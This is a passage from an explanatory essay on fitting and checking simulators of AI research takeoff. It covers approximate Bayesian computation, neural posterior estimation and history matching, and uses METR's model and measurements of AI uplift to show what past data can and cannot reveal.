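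With a very large number of draws, about 13% survive. Each exponent can still take almost any value between 0 and 1, but the three no longer vary independently. Among the surviving draws, β has a correlation of about 0.5 with α and 0.75 with ζ, because higher returns to labour or compute must be offset by faster-growing difficulty to give the same growth. These draws all lie close to the plane β = 0.43α + 0.59ζ.

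Two years after the handover, the survivors' software efficiency has grown at least fivefold, with a median of about 20-fold, and in about 8% of them it has reached infinity. Growth speeds up after the handover if α is larger than β. That was true of 50% of the draws before the comparison with past growth and is true of 43% of the survivors. If we accept only draws that give exactly fivefold growth, the figure is 45%. The comparison therefore greatly narrows the plausible combinations of exponents but barely changes the probability that growth will accelerate.

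Sadegh and Vrugt showed that GLUE with limits of acceptability is a special case of this procedure, in which every river flow reading serves as its own summary statistic. The choice of tolerance matters in both. A tolerance so wide that every draw passes returns the prior, as Sunnåker and colleagues point out, while a very narrow one accepts hardly any. Schmon, Cannon and Knoblauch (2020), in *Generalized Posteriors in Approximate Bayesian Computation*, show that any rule for accepting draws amounts to an assumption about the errors. Our rule treats fourfold and fivefold growth as equally good matches, which nobody really believes. Schmon and colleagues argue that such assumptions will always be wrong to some extent, but that a loose match may give some protection when the simulator is wrong.

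Summary statistics can lose information too. Sunnåker and colleagues simulate a system that flips between two states and summarise each run by its number of flips. Even when they accept only exact matches, the result differs considerably from the true posterior, because the count ignores when the flips happened. An average growth rate for software similarly hides any year in which labour and compute grew at unusual rates.

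### Training a network on simulated data

Rejecting 87% of draws wastes little compute when the simulator is one equation, but it is impractical for a slow simulator with many parameters. Neural posterior estimation uses every run. The modeller draws parameter sets from the prior, runs the simulator with each, and trains a neural network to predict a distribution of parameters from the simulated data. The modeller gives the network the real data only after training.

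Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, illustrate this with a simulator of someone throwing a ball at an unknown angle. They train a network on 1,000 simulated throws, then give it a throw of 13 metres. It returns a distribution of angles with two peaks, because a low throw and a high throw can both travel that far. A search for the best-fitting angle would have found one peak and might have missed the other.

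This method needs no tolerance, and a trained network can analyse new data in milliseconds, which might help forecasters who want to update every time METR publishes a measurement. Most of the computing goes into the training runs, and successful applications have usually used at least a few thousand. A larger problem arises when the real data look like nothing the simulator can produce. Deistler and colleagues warn that the network can then return a confident but meaningless answer. If a gust of wind carries the ball further than any simulated throw, for example, we can't rely on the network to return the angle that comes closest or a very wide distribution.

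Older methods also give wrong answers when the model is wrong, but a modeller can at least interpret those answers. According to *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026), standard Bayesian sampling with a wrong model settles, given enough data, on the parameter set whose predictions come closest to reality. Kelly, Frazier and Warne (2026), in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*, try to make the neural method safer by giving more weight to training runs that resemble the real data. The danger is serious for AI takeoff because the data most worth analysing are those that show something new.

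### Ruling out parameter sets in waves

History matching looks for parameter sets to discard instead of ones to keep. For each candidate the modeller calculates an implausibility:

I = |simulated − observed| / √(emulator variance + measurement variance + discrepancy variance)

An emulator is a fast statistical approximation of the simulator, and its variance reflects how far off that approximation might be. The discrepancy variance allows for faults in the simulator's structure. Modellers usually discard a parameter set if I is above 3. They then run the simulator at points in the remaining region, build a more accurate emulator there, and discard more sets. Each round is called a wave.

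Andrianakis, Vernon and colleagues applied history matching to a simulator of HIV in Uganda with 22 parameters in *Bayesian History Matching of Complex Infectious Disease Models Using Emulation* (2015). One run took between ten minutes and three hours, and they wanted to match 18 measurements at once. After nine waves, the remaining region was about a hundred-billionth of the original parameter space, and 65% of the runs inside it matched all 18 measurements. Plain ABC with uniform draws would have needed more than a hundred billion runs to find one such match.

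History matching saves effort partly because it rejects a parameter set that fails on one measurement, however well it fits the others. Andrianakis and colleagues could therefore leave two troublesome measurements out of the first wave and add them later. Iskauskas, Knobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Calibration of Non-Perturbative Models with History Matching*, calibrated a particle physics simulator to 432 measurements and needed emulators for only 127. They also stress that history matching can find several separate regions of good fits, or none at all. Methods that return a posterior will return one even if every parameter set fits badly.

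The drawback is that the modeller gets no probabilities. Implausibility can also be low because the variances are large, even when the fit is poor. Draw 3 in the table grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, a gap of 0.69 in natural logarithms. If the measurement error and the discrepancy each have a standard deviation of 0.1, its implausibility is 4.9 and we discard it. If we think the equation is cruder and raise the discrepancy's standard deviation to 0.3, the implausibility falls to 2.2 and we keep draw 3.

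The data can't separate discrepancy from wrong parameter values, so modellers usually ask experts how large the discrepancy is, as *History matching with probabilistic emulators and active learning* (2020) notes. A forecaster who uses history matching on a takeoff simulator would therefore have to state how wrong they think the equations are, which is uncomfortable but probably good practice.

### Two checks on the method

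Before trusting any of these methods, a modeller can run a recovery test, in which they pick a parameter set, simulate data with it and see whether the method finds it again. Our ABC example fails this test. Settings A and B produce the same past growth, so the same settings survive whichever of the two made the data.

Simulation-based calibration tests whether a method's stated uncertainty is right. The modeller draws a true value from the prior, simulates data with it, applies the method to get, say, 99 posterior samples, and finds where the true value ranks among them. The modeller repeats this many times. If the method works, all 100 positions are equally likely, so the true value should be in the lowest ten positions in about 10% of repetitions, and likewise for the highest ten. If it is in each of these groups far more often than that, the method's ranges are too narrow.

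*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) shows that what the test can detect depends on which quantity we rank. A method could get the range of each exponent right but miss the correlations between them. It would pass when we rank α, ζ and β separately, but could fail when we rank α − β, which the forecast depends on. *Prior-Posterior Derived-Predictive Consistency Checks for Post-Estimation Calculated Quantities of Interest (QOI-Check)* (2024) extends this kind of check to quantities calculated after the fit, and a forecaster should include the forecast among them.

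Deistler and colleagues point out that a method could also pass by ignoring the data and returning the prior every time.

Both tests take the simulator's equations as given, and a recent social simulator shows why that matters. In *Testing, not presuming, adequacy*, Shao, Li and colleagues (September 2026) modelled about 42,000 buyers in a Japanese market for second-hand luxury goods, divided into four groups by whether they bought online or in a shop and whether they lived in Japan. A language model wrote preference profiles for typical buyers, and a few numerical parameters controlled how simulated buyers chose brands.

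The recovery test went well. In one example, the estimates were 2.29, 0.35, 0.27 and 0.64 for true values of 2.00, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.65. The calibration check was roughly satisfactory, apart from one parameter whose ranges were too narrow. Shao and colleagues then compared the simulator with the real market. They measured how far the real data lay from the simulator's typical output and set a threshold distance that 95% of simulated markets fell within. In all four groups, the real data were 1.6 to 1.8 times the threshold distance from the typical output.

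The most persistent mismatch was in how expensive the purchased brands were. Shao and colleagues added a parameter to correct it. This brought the real data closer, to between 1.1 and 1.5 times the threshold, but still outside it in every group. They then checked statistics they had held out of the whole process and found that the model also failed to match how much buyers differed in the number of brands they bought. They concluded that a model in which people shop without influencing each other cannot reproduce this market.

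The network had still returned parameter estimates for the real buyers. Those estimates describe the settings of a simulator that does not resemble the market, so it is unclear what we can learn from them about anyone's behaviour. Shao and colleagues therefore separate two easily confused claims: that a method can recover parameters from the simulator's own output, and that real data identify those parameters in the world.

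### What the prior and the equations decide

In the ABC example, 43% of survivors accelerate after the handover, but that figure depends almost entirely on our choice of prior. METR's eight-parameter model assumes that labour's share of the research exponents, α/(α + ζ), is between 12% and 35%. With that prior, none of the survivors accelerate, because draws that pass our test accelerate only when the share is above about 46%. Both priors match past growth equally well, so better sampling, a neural network or more waves of history matching would make each result more precise without resolving the disagreement.

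Wrong equations are harder to notice. These methods can expose a structure that conflicts with the data, as they did for the luxury market, but they can't expose one that fits the past and fails later. Every survivor in our example assumes an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of exactly 1. If scarce compute will hold AI researchers back, all of the forecasts show growth that is too fast, and the range from fivefold to infinity doesn't account for that.

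A partial remedy is to include rival equations in the draws. Sunnåker and colleagues describe a version of ABC that first picks a model at random and then picks its parameters. Each model's share of the surviving draws estimates its probability. They warn that these shares can depend heavily on the priors and the summary statistics. Equations that differ only after the handover would survive in the same proportions as the modeller drew them. Running all the surviving models forward would still show how much the forecast depends on the choice of equations.

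### Choosing a measurement for what it would change

The survivors also help a forecaster decide what to measure next. The forecaster can use each one to simulate the result of a proposed measurement, then check how strongly the results correlate with the forecasts across the survivors. If the correlation is ρ, learning the result removes roughly a fraction ρ² of the variance in the forecast. If all survivors predict the same result, the measurement won't help narrow the forecast, however accurate it is.

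For takeoff speed in our example, the quantity of interest is α − β.

| Quantity learned exactly | Variance in α − β removed |
|---|---|
| Past growth of software efficiency | about 3% |
| β (difficulty) | about 5% |
| α (returns to labour) | about 53% |
| ζ (returns to compute) | about 56% |
| α and ζ together | about 96% |

Learning β tells us little about the quantity we want, the difference between α and β, because the two parameters are correlated. A survivor with a high β usually has a high α as well.

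Sadegh and Vrugt (2013), in *Approximate Bayesian Computation in hydrologic modeling*, summarise research which found that the variety of conditions in a river flow record matters more than its length. A hydrological model needs data from both wet and dry periods, because some of its parameters have an effect only in one or the other. With both represented, a few well-chosen days can be enough. The history of AI research has no equivalent of a dry period, because labour and compute have both kept growing.

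An AI company could run an experiment that gives some teams more staff and others more compute. Doubling labour alone would speed up progress by 15% in setting A and 62% in setting B, while doubling compute alone would speed it up by 62% in A and 15% in B. Even a rough experiment could distinguish the two settings. But it would cover only a twofold or fourfold change, while AI might multiply labour by thousands. Testing several team sizes would help, because a shrinking gain from each doubling would be an early sign that compute was holding research back. Experiments under unusual conditions can also expose faults in the equations, as the designed experiments on the PC12 model did, and the forecaster should be ready to change the equations if they do.

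### Measuring how much AI helps

Forecasts of the date of automation depend on other parameters, and these are easier to measure. In METR's eight-parameter model, the share of tasks that AI can do, f, sets the uplift from AI at 1/(1 − f). Combining this with the model's automation curve gives

uplift − 1 = (E/E½)^v

where E is effective compute, E½ is the level at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is the speed of automation. One measurement of uplift gives today's f. Two measurements some months apart give v, which is one of the two parameters that move the model's date most.

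In Anthropic's staff surveys, for example, estimates of coding uplift rose from 1.25-fold to fourfold in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3. If effective compute was growing 13-fold a year, it grew about 4.5-fold in that time, which gives a v of 1.7. The model's parameter 1/v is then 0.6, far below METR's range of 1.5 to 4.2. Automation may be much faster than METR assumed. But the estimates are for coding rather than all research, Anthropic's effective compute may have grown faster than the trend, and staff may have become more prone to exaggerate.

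Exaggeration leaves the estimated growth rate correct only if staff exaggerate uplift minus 1 by a constant factor. The survey figures imply that this quantity doubles about every two months. If staff had overstated uplift itself by 20% both times, the true uplifts would be 1.04 and 3.3, and the doubling time would be 1.2 months. If they had been right at first and the true later uplift was 2, the doubling time would be 3.5 months.

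Randomised trials avoid relying on people's impressions, but they are getting harder to run. METR randomly assigned software developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this design unreliable for newer AIs. Some developers declined to take part, or held back the tasks they expected AI to speed up most, so the measured uplift was probably too low. Many also had several AI agents working at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret. Repeating a flawed trial could still be worthwhile if the flaw stayed the same size, but it will presumably grow as AI improves and more people refuse to work without it.

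METR suggests some easier options. Researchers could use transcripts to estimate how long a person would have taken to do the work of AI agents, give older AIs the tasks that people now give newer ones, or count how many kinds of task become automated each year. Comparing old and new AIs on the same work seems especially promising because it measures the change directly and doesn't require anyone to give up AI.

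Company reports cover the whole research process, but they combine many causes in one number. According to *Decrypt*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The steady progress could mean that uplift was small, or that uplift was large but extra labour adds little without extra compute, and these explanations lead to very different forecasts. In an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Even the basic finding may therefore depend on how and when the company measures it. Separate quarterly figures for uplift, research staff and experiment compute would be much more useful than a verdict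 on whether progress had sped up.

None of these measures of uplift would settle how fast takeoff will be, because they reveal little about α and ζ.

### Why older data can't test automation

Modellers normally test a simulator by running it from a past date and comparing the result with what happened. AI automated too little research before 2025 for this test to work on METR's model.

Suppose AI could do 37.5% of research tasks in January 2026, and effective compute had been growing 13-fold a year. We can run the automation curve back to January 2023 at both ends of METR's range.

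| 1/v | Tasks automated in January 2023 | Effect on research speed then | Time from 2026 to 99% automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.0 years |
| 4.2 | 8.8% | 1.9% | 8.4 years |

The effect on research speed assumes a labour exponent of 0.21, the middle of METR's ranges. Choosing between the two rows would require measuring the speed of software progress in 2023 to within about 2%, and published estimates differ by far more than that. A simulator could therefore reproduce the years from 2015 to 2023 perfectly and still be wrong about automation by several years. Testing a simulator against those years does check the part of the model in which people do the research, and it can rule out values of β that conflict with past growth, but it should not add to anyone's confidence in v.

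### What a forecaster should publish

Many modellers in other fields don't report how they fitted their simulators. Andrianakis and colleagues cite a review of 131 studies that used cancer simulators. Only 87 of the studies gave any information about their calibration methods, and only 27 used a formal measure of fit. AI forecasters could do better fairly easily, since their simulators are small.

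The most useful thing to publish is the acceptable set, as a file of parameter sets, with the prior, the data and the tolerance that produced it. Readers who disagree with the prior could then reweight the sets without rebuilding the simulator. A table with a range for each parameter is not a substitute. In our example, the ranges for α, ζ and β would each cover almost everything from 0 to 1, and 87% of parameter sets drawn independently from those ranges would conflict with past growth. The forecaster should therefore also publish the correlations, or an equation like β = 0.43α + 0.59ζ where one exists.

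A forecaster should report the highest and lowest acceptable forecasts alongside the median, with the parameter sets that produce them. Random sampling can miss these extremes, so the forecaster should search for them directly. Publishing the parameters lets experts object if the set behind an extreme is absurd, which is a good way to find information that the prior left out. The forecaster should also show how the main result changes under another reasonable prior, because a 43% chance of acceleration is much less informative if another such prior gives 0%.

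Finally, the forecaster can say which decisions make sense across the whole set of surviving settings. Deistler and colleagues describe the standard approach of averaging each action's loss over the posterior and choosing the action with the lowest average. Where the posterior mostly repeats the prior, it is safer to check first whether the best action changes from one surviving setting to another. Suppose a regulator wants to retest AIs each time software efficiency doubles. Even at the slowest surviving setting, software efficiency grows about threefold in the first year after the handover, so the regulator would need at least one retest that year under any of them. How many more it would need depends on α − β. A regulator that can't wait for α − β to be measured would do better to trigger retests by measured growth than to fix their dates in advance, although at the fastest settings no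 schedule of tests could keep up.
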